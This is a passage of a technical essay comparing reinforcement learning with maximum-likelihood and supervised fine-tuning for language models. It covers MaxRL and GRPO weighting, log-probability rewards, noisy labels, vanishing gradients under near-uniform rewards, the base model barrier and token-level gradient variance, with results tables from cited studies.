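$$\nabla \log p = \nabla\, \text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \nabla\, \text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \nabla\, \text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

Pass@1 is the pass rate itself, so the first term is the RL gradient, which is why Tajwar and colleagues call expected reward a first-order approximation to log-likelihood. The gradient of pass@$k$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, and dividing it by $k$ gives the $k$-th term, $(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$. These terms form a geometric series that sums to $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$. When $p$ is close to 1, the later terms nearly vanish and the RL gradient approximates the full sum well. When $p$ is 0.001, the first term supplies only a thousandth of the total.

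Stopping after $T$ terms multiplies $\nabla p$ by $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$, which is at most $T$. The table compares this weight with the others. For GRPO, Tajwar and colleagues derive a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, because GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that input.

| Pass rate | RL | GRPO | MaxRL, $T=16$ | MaxRL, $T=128$ | Likelihood |
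|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 31.6 | 15.9 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 31.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO puts as much weight on inputs the model almost always solves as on those it almost never solves. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show equivalently that GRPO approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The slope of this function is steepest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. They also show that fine-tuning a model on its own correct samples approximately maximises $\log p$.

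The MaxRL estimator uses the fact that the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct output, is the average of $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over correct outputs. If $K$ of $N$ samples are correct, MaxRL divides the sum of their gradients by $K$, while REINFORCE divides it by $N$. With one success in 16 samples, REINFORCE scales that sample's gradient by 1/16, while MaxRL uses it in full.

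MaxRL makes no update when every sample fails. The probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$, and when at least one sample succeeds, the estimate equals $\nabla p / p$ on average. Their product, the expected update, has exactly the weight for $T = N$. Drawing more samples therefore brings the MaxRL objective closer to log-likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces the noise.

In practice, Tajwar and colleagues subtract the average reward $\bar r$ and then divide by it, which gives each sample a weight of $(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$. (This version stops one term earlier, at $T = N-1$.) A single success among 16 samples gets a weight of 15. GRPO would give it 3.9, much less than one would expect from the table, which uses the true standard deviation instead of GRPO's estimate from the samples.

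### Results against GRPO and RLOO

Image classification allows a direct comparison with exact maximum likelihood because a classifier gives a probability for every label. Tajwar and colleagues trained a standard image network from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with a reward of 1 for sampling the right label. REINFORCE barely improved, and its pass rates were still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps. MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood with 1,024 or more samples per image, and GRPO performed better than REINFORCE but worse than MaxRL. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) also reports that REINFORCE fails and that GRPO gets intermediate results.

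The problem is more severe in this experiment than it is for language models. An untrained classifier has a pass rate of about 0.001 on every image, so at first the factor $1/p$ mostly makes every step about 1,000 times larger. Tajwar and colleagues tried learning rates only up to ten times the one they used, so a much larger one might have allowed REINFORCE to learn. They also note that REINFORCE produces usable gradients on a pre-trained model, though these are still weak on hard inputs.

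Their other experiments used language models or small Transformers that could already solve some problems. The main comparison methods were GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each sample is the average reward of the other samples for the same input.

| Model and task | Measure | RLOO | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-million-parameter Transformer, mazes | pass@1 | – | 39.6 | 84.4 |
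| | pass@256 | – | 43.0 | 94.3 |
| SmolLM2 (360 million), school maths (GSM8K) | pass@1 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| | pass@1024 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), competition maths (AIME 2025) | problems solved in 4,096 tries | – | 23 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

In a separate maze experiment, RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes over the training problems, and MaxRL overtook them only at around 30.

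MaxRL helped most when the model had many attempts at each problem. Qwen3 solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once before any RL, and GRPO did not raise that number. The gains were smaller when a majority vote chose a single final answer. On the MATH-500 benchmark, MaxRL scored 74.0% and GRPO scored 72.4%. On AIME 2025, MaxRL scored 26.7% and GRPO scored 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

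MaxRL's win on pass@1 is a little surprising, because RLOO trains on pass@1. MaxRL also beat PKPO, which trained directly on pass@16, by 60.3 to 53.6 on pass@16 for GSM8K. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) reports a consistent result for an update equal to MaxRL's without the pass@1 term. If a model could solve every training problem, all these objectives would have the same optimum. Expected reward therefore probably falls short during training, because inputs with a low pass rate contribute so little that the model stops improving on them.

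Apart from the ones on ImageNet, these experiments compare one kind of RL with another. They show that the weighting of inputs can limit RL's performance, but not that this weighting explains why SFT on reference texts beat RL on tasks like CommonGen. In a small experiment closer to sequence-level metrics, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded shorter paths through a maze with a score between 0 and 1 and maximised the logarithm of the expected score. This again beat GRPO by a wide margin.

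### How far to favour hard inputs

Giving hard inputs more weight does not always help, because the estimate for such an input often rests on one or two lucky samples. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) compared many weightings on competitive programming problems, with 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. Focusing on hard problems made the updates more informative but noisier. It helped most early in training, while focusing on medium-difficulty problems worked better later. The paper's own method changes the weighting during training. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed weighting.

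In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) treats the emphasis on hard inputs as a setting, $\gamma$, and follows the gradient $p^{-\gamma}\nabla p$. RL corresponds to $\gamma = 0$ and maximum likelihood to $\gamma = 1$, and larger values favour hard inputs even more. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each objective. When one of 16 samples succeeds, the estimator multiplies that sample's gradient by 1/16 at $\gamma = 0$, by 1 at $\gamma = 1$ and by 8.5 at $\gamma = 2$. The noise also grows with $\gamma$, fastest for inputs with low pass rates. The best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, on the evaluation metric and on how easily each pass rate can change, so Zheng concludes that maximum likelihood is only a reference point. *RL2ML* is theoretical and includes no training runs.

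### Long answers

The gap between probability and log-probability is largest for long texts. Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, which is a very good prediction. The probability of the whole answer is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. If the model were rewarded only for reproducing the answer exactly, it would receive a reward about once in 38,000 samples.

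Now suppose the model writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before the answer, and a better chain raises the probability of each answer token to 0.91. The probability of the whole answer rises from 0.00003 to 0.00008, so a reward equal to this probability improves by only 0.00005. The log-probability improves from −10.5 to −9.4, a difference large enough to train on.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested this at Meta's research lab FAIR. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR consist of maths problems with short answers that a program can check. Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long answers, and NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs. In each RL run, the model wrote a chain of thought $z$, and the researchers computed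 a reward from the reference answer $a^*$:

- The binary reward is 1 if the answer the model samples after $z$ matches $a^*$, and 0 otherwise.
- The probability reward is $\pi(a^* \mid x, z)$. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as VeriFree. It equals the binary reward on average but is less noisy, because the model doesn't have to sample an answer.
- The average-probability reward is the mean probability of the tokens in $a^*$.
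- The log-probability reward is $\log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$. A variant divides it by the length of the answer.
- JEPO, also from 2025, takes the logarithm of the average probability over several chains of thought (four here). This is an estimate of the log-likelihood of the reference answer over all chains, whereas the plain log-probability reward averages the logarithms and so gives a lower bound on it.

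The results for Llama on one short-answer dataset and one long-answer dataset were:

| Training | MATH, correct | MATH, perplexity | NuminaProof, perplexity | NuminaProof, tokens in chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Binary reward | 42.7% | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability | 44.0% | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
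| Log-probability | 43.3% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| JEPO | – | – | 3.04 | 34 |
| SFT without a chain of thought | 14.4% | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On short answers, all the rewards worked about equally well when the model picked its most likely answer. When answers were sampled, the model trained on log-probability got 34.7% correct, against 41.4% for the one trained on the binary reward. Training on log-probability spreads some probability over every plausible answer, which improves perplexity but makes sampled answers less accurate. SFT's low score on MATH is weak evidence about SFT in general, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the SFT model to give the answer with no reasoning.

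On long answers, binary and probability rewards collapsed. VeriFree left Llama's perplexity on proofs unchanged and made it worse on Alpaca, where it rose from 3.85 to 4.84. Log-probability rewards matched SFT on both long-answer datasets with both models. The gradients explain why:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[\pi(a^* \mid x,z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi(a^* \mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)\big)\big]$$

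$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)\big]$$

Both gradients contain the SFT gradient, $\nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$. The probability reward multiplies it by 0.00003 in the 100-token example, while the log-probability reward does not scale it down, however unlikely the answer is.

On long answers, log-probability rewards matched SFT largely because the model stopped doing much reasoning before it answered, which made the training nearly equivalent to SFT. The chain of thought shrank to between 5 and 17 tokens, including formatting tokens, though it was sometimes slightly longer with JEPO. On short answers, the chain also shrank at first but then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, longer chains tended to go with lower log-probabilities for the reference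 answer, which would push the model towards shorter chains. They can't fully explain why the chains never recovered on long answers.

A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short chains both preserved the reasoning but hurt performance. Starting with SFT on answers preceded by chains of thought kept the chain length stable, but performance only matched that of ordinary SFT. JEPO did beat SFT on long answers after about ten times as much training.

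Taking the logarithm therefore removes one cause of RL's failure on long reference texts, but in these experiments it only brought RL up to the level of SFT. The comparison also favoured SFT because it measured perplexity on the reference, which SFT is trained to minimize, and nobody rated the proofs or answers themselves.

### Wrong labels

An input can have a low pass rate because it is hard or because its label is wrong, and the factor $1/p$ is the same in both cases. Imagine 100 training problems, 5 of which have a wrong answer in the key. Each problem has its own sigmoid score, as in the earlier example, and the model gives the wrong answers in the key with a probability of 0.01. The 5 bad problems would account for these shares of the total gradient:

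| Pass rate on the 95 good problems | RL | MaxRL, $T=16$ | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 13% | 51% |

The objection is therefore sound in principle, and the problem gets worse as the model masters the good examples. Truncation reduces the damage in MaxRL but doesn't eliminate it. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the MaxRL estimator, gives an example in which the only success in 8 samples gets 8 times the weight it would get in REINFORCE. That sample would get the same weight even if it counted as a success only because it matched a wrong label.

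How much this matters depends on the kind of error. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes random wrong answers, such as an integer drawn between 1 and 1,000, from wrong answers that a language model produced. A model will rarely hit a random integer, so usually all its samples fail and neither REINFORCE nor MaxRL makes an update. If the wrong answer came from a similar model, the model in training may give it quite often, in which case the pass rate is not low and plain RL reinforces the answer too. Likelihood weighting adds the most risk for wrong answers that the model gives occasionally.

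SFT is more exposed to unreliable references than either, because it trains on the reference even if the model would never produce it. The low weight that RL puts on improbable answers gives some protection that maximum likelihood lacks. Standard corrections for noisy labels don't carry over easily. One common method estimates how often each label gets replaced by each other label, but the possible wrong answers to an open question don't form a fixed set of classes, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out.

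Tajwar and colleagues did not test MaxRL with deliberately corrupted labels, so we don't know how sensitive it is to them in practice. ImageNet contains some wrong labels, but both MaxRL and exact maximum likelihood learned far more from it than REINFORCE did.

Rewarding correct results can also reinforce incorrect reasoning. Guu and colleagues trained a model to translate instructions into small programs, rewarding any program that produced the right result. They found at least 1,600 such programs per example on average, almost all of which did not match the instruction's meaning. RL and maximum likelihood both reinforce these programs in proportion to their current probability. If a wrong program is 100 times as probable as the right one, it gets about 99% of the gradient for that example. Dividing by $p$, as maximum likelihood does, scales both programs' gradients equally, so the split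 stays the same. Guu and colleagues got better results than either method by weighting all rewarded programs more evenly and adding randomness to the search for them.

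## Rare and uniform rewards, and the gradients they remove

MaxRL gives a rare success a large weight, but when all the samples for an input fail, neither MaxRL nor GRPO gets an update from that input. Researchers often blame this on "sparse rewards", a phrase they use for three different conditions.

### Three conditions called sparsity

In the mildest case, the reward is computed only once the text is finished, as with ROUGE, BLEU or a check on the final answer to a maths problem. A single score for the whole text doesn't separate good tokens from bad ones, so estimates of the gradient are noisy, but the gradient itself can still be large.

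A reward can also be sparse in the usual sense of being zero for nearly every output the model samples, for example on a maths problem with a pass rate of 0.001.

The gradient can also be small when rewards are well above zero, if every output gets nearly the same reward. Suppose all of a model's summaries of an article score between 0.29 and 0.31 on ROUGE. Shifting probability from one summary to another then barely changes the expected reward. If they all scored exactly 0.3, the expected reward would be 0.3 however the model divided its probability among them, so the gradient would be zero. A reward that is almost always zero causes the same problem because it is also nearly uniform.

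### A bound on the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, measured uniformity by the reward standard deviation, which is how much the reward varies among the outputs a model samples for one input. They proved that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected gradient for an input $x$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x)\| \le 6\, T\, \kappa \cdot \mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3}$$

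Here $T$ is the length of the output, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. (Formally, $\kappa$ is the largest norm of the logits' Jacobian over all prefixes.)

The proof subtracts the mean reward as a baseline, which doesn't change the expected gradient, and then splits the outputs by whether their reward is within $c$ of the mean. Outputs within $c$ have weights no larger than $c$, so together they contribute at most $2T\kappa c$. The others can have larger weights, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4T\kappa\,\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$. Choosing $c = \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ gives a total bound of $6T\kappa\,\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$.

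If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and the pass rate is 0.001, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999}$, or 0.032. Its 2/3 power is 0.1, which makes the bound $0.6\,T\kappa$. This is not very tight, since the limit on the rewards alone guarantees a bound of $2T\kappa$. In the sigmoid example from the previous section, the true gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is the square of the standard deviation, or 0.001. The theorem guarantees that the gradient shrinks to zero as the rewards become uniform, but it is less useful for estimating the gradient's size.

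The bound does not depend on the expected reward. If incorrect outputs earned 0.5 instead of 0, the model would start with an expected reward of 0.5005, but the standard deviation would halve to 0.016 and the gradient would be even smaller. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is another way to describe the factor of $p$ that separates $\nabla p$ from $\nabla \log p$. The theorem also applies to rewards such as ROUGE that are rarely zero, and to PPO, whose gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each round of updates.

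SFT has no such problem, because its gradient stays large until the model fits the reference well.

### Groups in which every sample scores the same

GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group of samples, which looks as though it should cancel the effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that it only partly does. If $k$ of $G$ samples are correct, the GRPO update for that input is exactly

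$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and incorrect samples. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. Without the division it would be the square of the standard deviation, so dividing removes one of two such factors.

When the samples are all correct or all incorrect, every reward equals the group mean, so the update is zero. For $G$ samples and a pass rate of $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With 8 samples and a pass rate of 0.001, it happens 99.2% of the time, and the average GRPO update in the sigmoid example is about 176 times smaller than at a pass rate of 0.5. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be 250 times smaller, so GRPO hardly helps with inputs this hard unless the groups are much larger.

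Such groups are common in practice. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 maths problems from the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of 8 would produce no update, some because the problem is too easy and others because it is too hard. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the updates in actual training with 8 samples per problem. Problems that the model failed to learn contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. When the hard problems did contribute, GRPO scaled their rewards up slightly more than those of easy problems, so the scaling does not explain why the model failed to learn them.

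*DAPO* (2025) introduced a popular way to handle groups in which every attempt gets the same reward: discard them and sample other problems until the batch is full. Every group in the batch then contributes a gradient, but the model still learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Keeping the uniform groups can be worse if there is a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model only on 190 problems where 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. The reward signal vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

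### The GRUE reanalysis

Overlap metrics rarely give every sample the same score, but the scores may still vary too little to give a useful gradient. Razin and colleagues checked this by rerunning the GRUE experiments with small changes that made the comparison fairer. For example, RL and SFT now used the same film reviews, and the question-answering model no longer received SFT on additional datasets. For each of 5,000 training inputs per task, they sampled ten outputs from the pre-trained base model and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

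On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, many inputs had a low mean reward and a standard deviation near zero. CommonGen had a noticeable number of such inputs, and film reviews had very few. The outputs suggest that this happened because the base model often continued the input text instead of answering the question or describing the table. These continuations are about equally bad, so their scores barely differ.

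The table shows each model's reward, from 0 to 1, on held-out inputs. The last two columns show the correlation, across training inputs, between an input's reward standard deviation before training and how much training changed its average reward.

| Task | Before | RL | SFT | Correlation, RL | Correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.537 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.443 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
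| CommonGen | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.255 | 0.284 | 0.308 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DailyDialog | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.180 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.498 | 0.565 | 0.547 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, RL changed the model's behavior mostly on inputs whose rewards already varied, while SFT changed it fairly evenly across inputs. Across the seven tasks, RL did worse relative to SFT where more inputs had a small reward standard deviation. Using NLPO instead of PPO gave similar results.

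Uniform rewards explain NarrativeQA best, since RL achieved nothing there. They explain CommonGen less well, because the correlation for RL is only 0.18 and copying the prompt was clearly part of the problem. In translation, RL reached a higher reward than SFT on the training inputs (0.239 against 0.226), so slow optimisation can't explain its lower score. The cause may be a change of sampling method between training and testing, as in Ramamurthy and colleagues' translation runs.

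### Exact gradients and training time

Another possible explanation for the GRUE results is that RL fails because it estimates the gradient badly. If good outputs are rare, a few samples will usually miss them. More samples would fix the estimate, but they would not help if the true gradient is close to zero.

To separate the two, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR10) and pairs of sentences rated for similarity (STS-B). During "pre-training", each example had several labels, all treated as correct, so the network learned to divide its probability among them. During fine-tuning, only one label was correct and earned a reward of 1, while all others earned −1. For 10% of the examples, they chose a correct label that was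 not among the earlier ones. The network gave this label almost no probability, so a sampled label would almost always have earned −1.

Even with exact gradients, RL did not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, though it easily did on the other 90%. SFT quickly learned both kinds. The result was much the same when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a decent starting reward doesn't help. Poor sampling therefore can't be the only cause of RL's failures, but it may still contribute a great deal in text generation, where nobody can compute the exact gradient.

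Razin and colleagues also proved how large the difference in training time can be, in a simplified setting. The model is a linear classifier, the inputs are orthogonal to one another, and the learning rate is tiny. For an input that the model gets wrong, with its remaining probability spread equally over the wrong labels, the time until the correct label becomes the most likely one is

$$t_{\text{RL}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{STD}^2}\right), \qquad t_{\text{SFT}} = O\!\left(\ln \frac{1}{\mathrm{STD}}\right)$$

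RL's training time is at least a constant times $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while SFT's is at most a constant times $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. Both need to raise the correct label's logit by roughly $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the label's initial probability. SFT raises it at a nearly constant speed, but RL's speed is proportional to the label's current probability, so RL starts extremely slowly and speeds up only once the label is fairly likely. With rewards of 1 and −1, lowering $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million increases $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ a thousandfold, but increases $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$ only from 2.8 to 6.2.

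Real language models share parameters across inputs, so progress on one input can help with another. The linear setting rules this out, so the actual gap could be much smaller.

### Failed remedies and a small warm start

Razin and colleagues tried three standard ways to help RL make progress on NarrativeQA. They raised the learning rate to 10, 100 and 1,000 times its default. They raised the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's distribution and makes its outputs more varied. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its probability.

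| Change to RL on NarrativeQA | Test reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.116 |
| Learning rate × 10, × 100, × 1,000 | 0.020, 0.048, 0.012 |
| Temperature 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.118, 0.104, 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 0.113, 0.019, 0.013 |
| SFT before RL | 0.544 |

A higher learning rate enlarges the whole update, so inputs with a tiny gradient still contribute only a tiny share of it. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, has the same limitation because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch. A higher temperature and an entropy bonus make the outputs more varied, but almost all variations of a text are bad, so the extra variety seldom includes a good answer.

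Only SFT worked, raising RL's score from 0.116 to 0.544. This gain overstates how much SFT helped RL, because SFT alone scored 0.537. On ToTTo, RL after SFT scored 0.439, slightly below SFT alone. RL therefore added little on held-out inputs after a full warm start.

RL's contribution is clearer after a smaller warm start. When SFT used only 1% of the NarrativeQA inputs and 40% of the usual number of steps, RL still reached 96% of the training reward that it achieved after full SFT. Its reward was about 0.52, compared with 0.49 for SFT on all the inputs with no RL. The short SFT stage alone left the model clearly worse than full SFT did, but it greatly reduced the number of inputs with near-uniform rewards. On this task, a small share of the labelled examples was enough to teach the model what kind of output to produce, and RL could then provide much of the remaining improvement.

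### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds that how far RL can improve a base model depends on the probability that model gives to the correct response.

The theory requires strong assumptions. The model is linear, so training changes only the weights applied to a fixed set of features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, made of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. The reward is 1 for that response and 0 for anything else. Some weight vector of length 1 must score every correct token at least $\gamma$ higher than the alternatives, given a correct prefix.

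Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$. A variant of policy gradient can then raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ using about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries (scored outputs), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no method with the same information can do much better. The term $1/\alpha$ is roughly the number of samples it takes to see one correct response, so an $\alpha$ of 0.001 is manageable. If the base model is no better than random guessing, however, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$. With 32 possible tokens and responses of 128 tokens, $1/\alpha$ is about $10^{193}$.

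Most base models are good on some prompts and almost never right on others. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this with the likelihood quantile, $Q(\varepsilon)$, which is the probability of the correct response at the boundary between the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts and the rest. If a base model gives the correct response a probability of 0.01 on 90% of prompts and $k^{-N}$ on the other 10%, then $Q(0.2)$ is 0.01, and RL can reach 20% error with a number of queries proportional to $1/Q(0.2) = 100$. To reach 5% error, the model has to learn some of the prompts in the other 10%. $Q(0.05)$ is $k^{-N}$, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with response length.

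RL can need exponentially many queries to get substantially below the base model's error, a limit called the base model barrier. More supervised training lowers this barrier, because a base model trained on $n$ labelled examples has an error of about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other supervised algorithm avoids the barrier in general. These are worst-case results, however, and on real data a model may learn something from the prompts it can solve that helps with those it can't.

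With a reward for each step, the number of tries no longer grows exponentially with the length of the response. If a checker can confirm after every token whether the response is correct so far, the learner can find the tokens one at a time. This takes on the order of $k$ tries for each of $N$ tokens, or 4,096 in the example, instead of $k^N$ tries for the whole response. The base model then only has to give a reasonable probability to the correct next token after a correct prefix. The corresponding measure is the token-level likelihood quantile.

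In a simulation with these values of $k$ and $N$, the prompts came from 32 clusters. On 4 of these clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. RL with a reward at the end made no progress on those 4, but RL with step-by-step rewards did.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 before and after its post-training, with 64 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but each model failed some problems on every attempt. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because a model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem would fail all 64 attempts 94% of the time, and 0.001 is far from exponentially small.

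The barrier also matters less for summaries and translations than for maths. Many different summaries are acceptable, and ROUGE gives credit for partial matches, so the model can get some reward without finding one exact string.

### Tests on larger models

The models in the GRUE experiments had at most 220 million parameters. The gradient bound holds for a model of any size, but model size could affect how often rewards are close to uniform and how much this slows training.

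Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested language models of up to 3 billion parameters with reward models of up to 8 billion. In the main experiment, they started from a supervised checkpoint of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained it on general instructions with seven different rewards. One, a strong public reward model, stood in for true human preferences. Another ranked all outputs in the same order but gave them scores that were closer together. All seven were on the same overall scale.

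The squeezed reward never ranked two outputs wrongly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards that varied more. Across the six rewards other than the true one, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one pass over the data, and of 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. In the first couple of passes, training on one imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. But imperfect rewards stopped helping sooner and could eventually make the model worse.

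This is good evidence that near-uniform rewards slow training at a larger scale, even after a warm start. The corresponding theorem for language models in general is much weaker than the one for linear classifiers. Its lower bound on training time scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises the bound only tenfold.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that, given 32 attempts at each problem in a large maths dataset, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems. Two standard remedies failed on a set of hard problems. An entropy bonus made the model's outputs increasingly random without increasing the number of problems it could solve, and training directly on pass@$k$ didn't help either. Giving the model the beginning of a correct solution can make a large difference, however. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), adding solution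 prefixes of increasing length to hard maths problems raised the average reward from 0.091 to 0.790.

Step-by-step rewards help less than the theory suggests, because it is hard to build an accurate checker for partial answers. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the task of finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its ten long arms, which it never solved. They tried two methods that score each step by completing the answer from that point several times and counting the successes. No completion succeeded, so every step scored zero. When a stronger model did the completions, many steps received useful scores, but the model in training began to repeat characters and still solved nothing.

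Plain RL with a reward only at the end did work when the training data also included smaller graphs, with five arms of five nodes each. The choice of easy examples mattered. With only two arms, the model learned to check two arms and stop, and with arms of two nodes it learned to look up the answer directly, neither of which helps on the large graph. When Qu and colleagues mixed in easier maths problems, the model solved fewer hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. Easy examples probably help only when they require the same procedure as the hard ones, which is easier to arrange with graphs than with competition maths.

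The finding about the small warm start is the least settled of these. Qu and colleagues report that training on expert solutions before RL often limited how much the model gained from RL. Their model could already attempt maths problems, whereas T5 on NarrativeQA first had to learn that the task was to answer the question.

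## Gradient variance when one score covers many tokens

If an input's possible outputs all get nearly the same reward, its expected gradient is close to zero, and drawing more samples doesn't help. On other inputs the expected gradient is large enough to learn from, but REINFORCE has to estimate it from a few sampled outputs, and a single estimate can be little better than random.

### One reward times a sum over tokens

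For one sampled output, REINFORCE multiplies the reward by a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat g = r(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The score term $s_t$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make token $t$ more probable. Given the tokens before it, this term averages zero, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1. The products of score terms from different positions therefore average zero too, which leaves

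$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{t} s_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\,\|s_t\|^2$$

If each of the $T$ tokens adds about $v$ to the gradient's variance, the total variance is about $Tv$. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare this growth to a random walk. The useful part of any one token's update does not grow with length, because it depends only on how much the choice of that token changes the expected reward.

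Suppose a model has written "the cat" and assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "sat" and "lay" as the next word. Choosing "sat" over "lay" raises the expected reward by 0.01. Rewards average 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which comes mostly from choices elsewhere in the text. For the logit that decides between the two words, the score term is +0.5 when the model samples "sat" and −0.5 when it samples "lay". The expected update is 0.0025, but a single sample gives roughly +0.17 or −0.17. Averaging about 4,700 samples would reduce the standard error to the size of the expected update.

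MLE avoids this problem because every token has its own target and training doesn't require sampling an output. If the reference contains "sat", the gradient for this logit is +0.5, whatever the quality of the rest of the text. The only noise comes from which training examples are in the batch, and RL has that noise too.

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured how response length affects gradient variance by sampling 128 responses to one maths question from Qwen2.5-7B. The squared distance between a response's gradient and the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to the response's length, at least in the attention weights of the last layer. The paper's method gives long responses less weight. On an arithmetic puzzle, it brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 87% accuracy in 375 steps, while DAPO without it needed 1,000.

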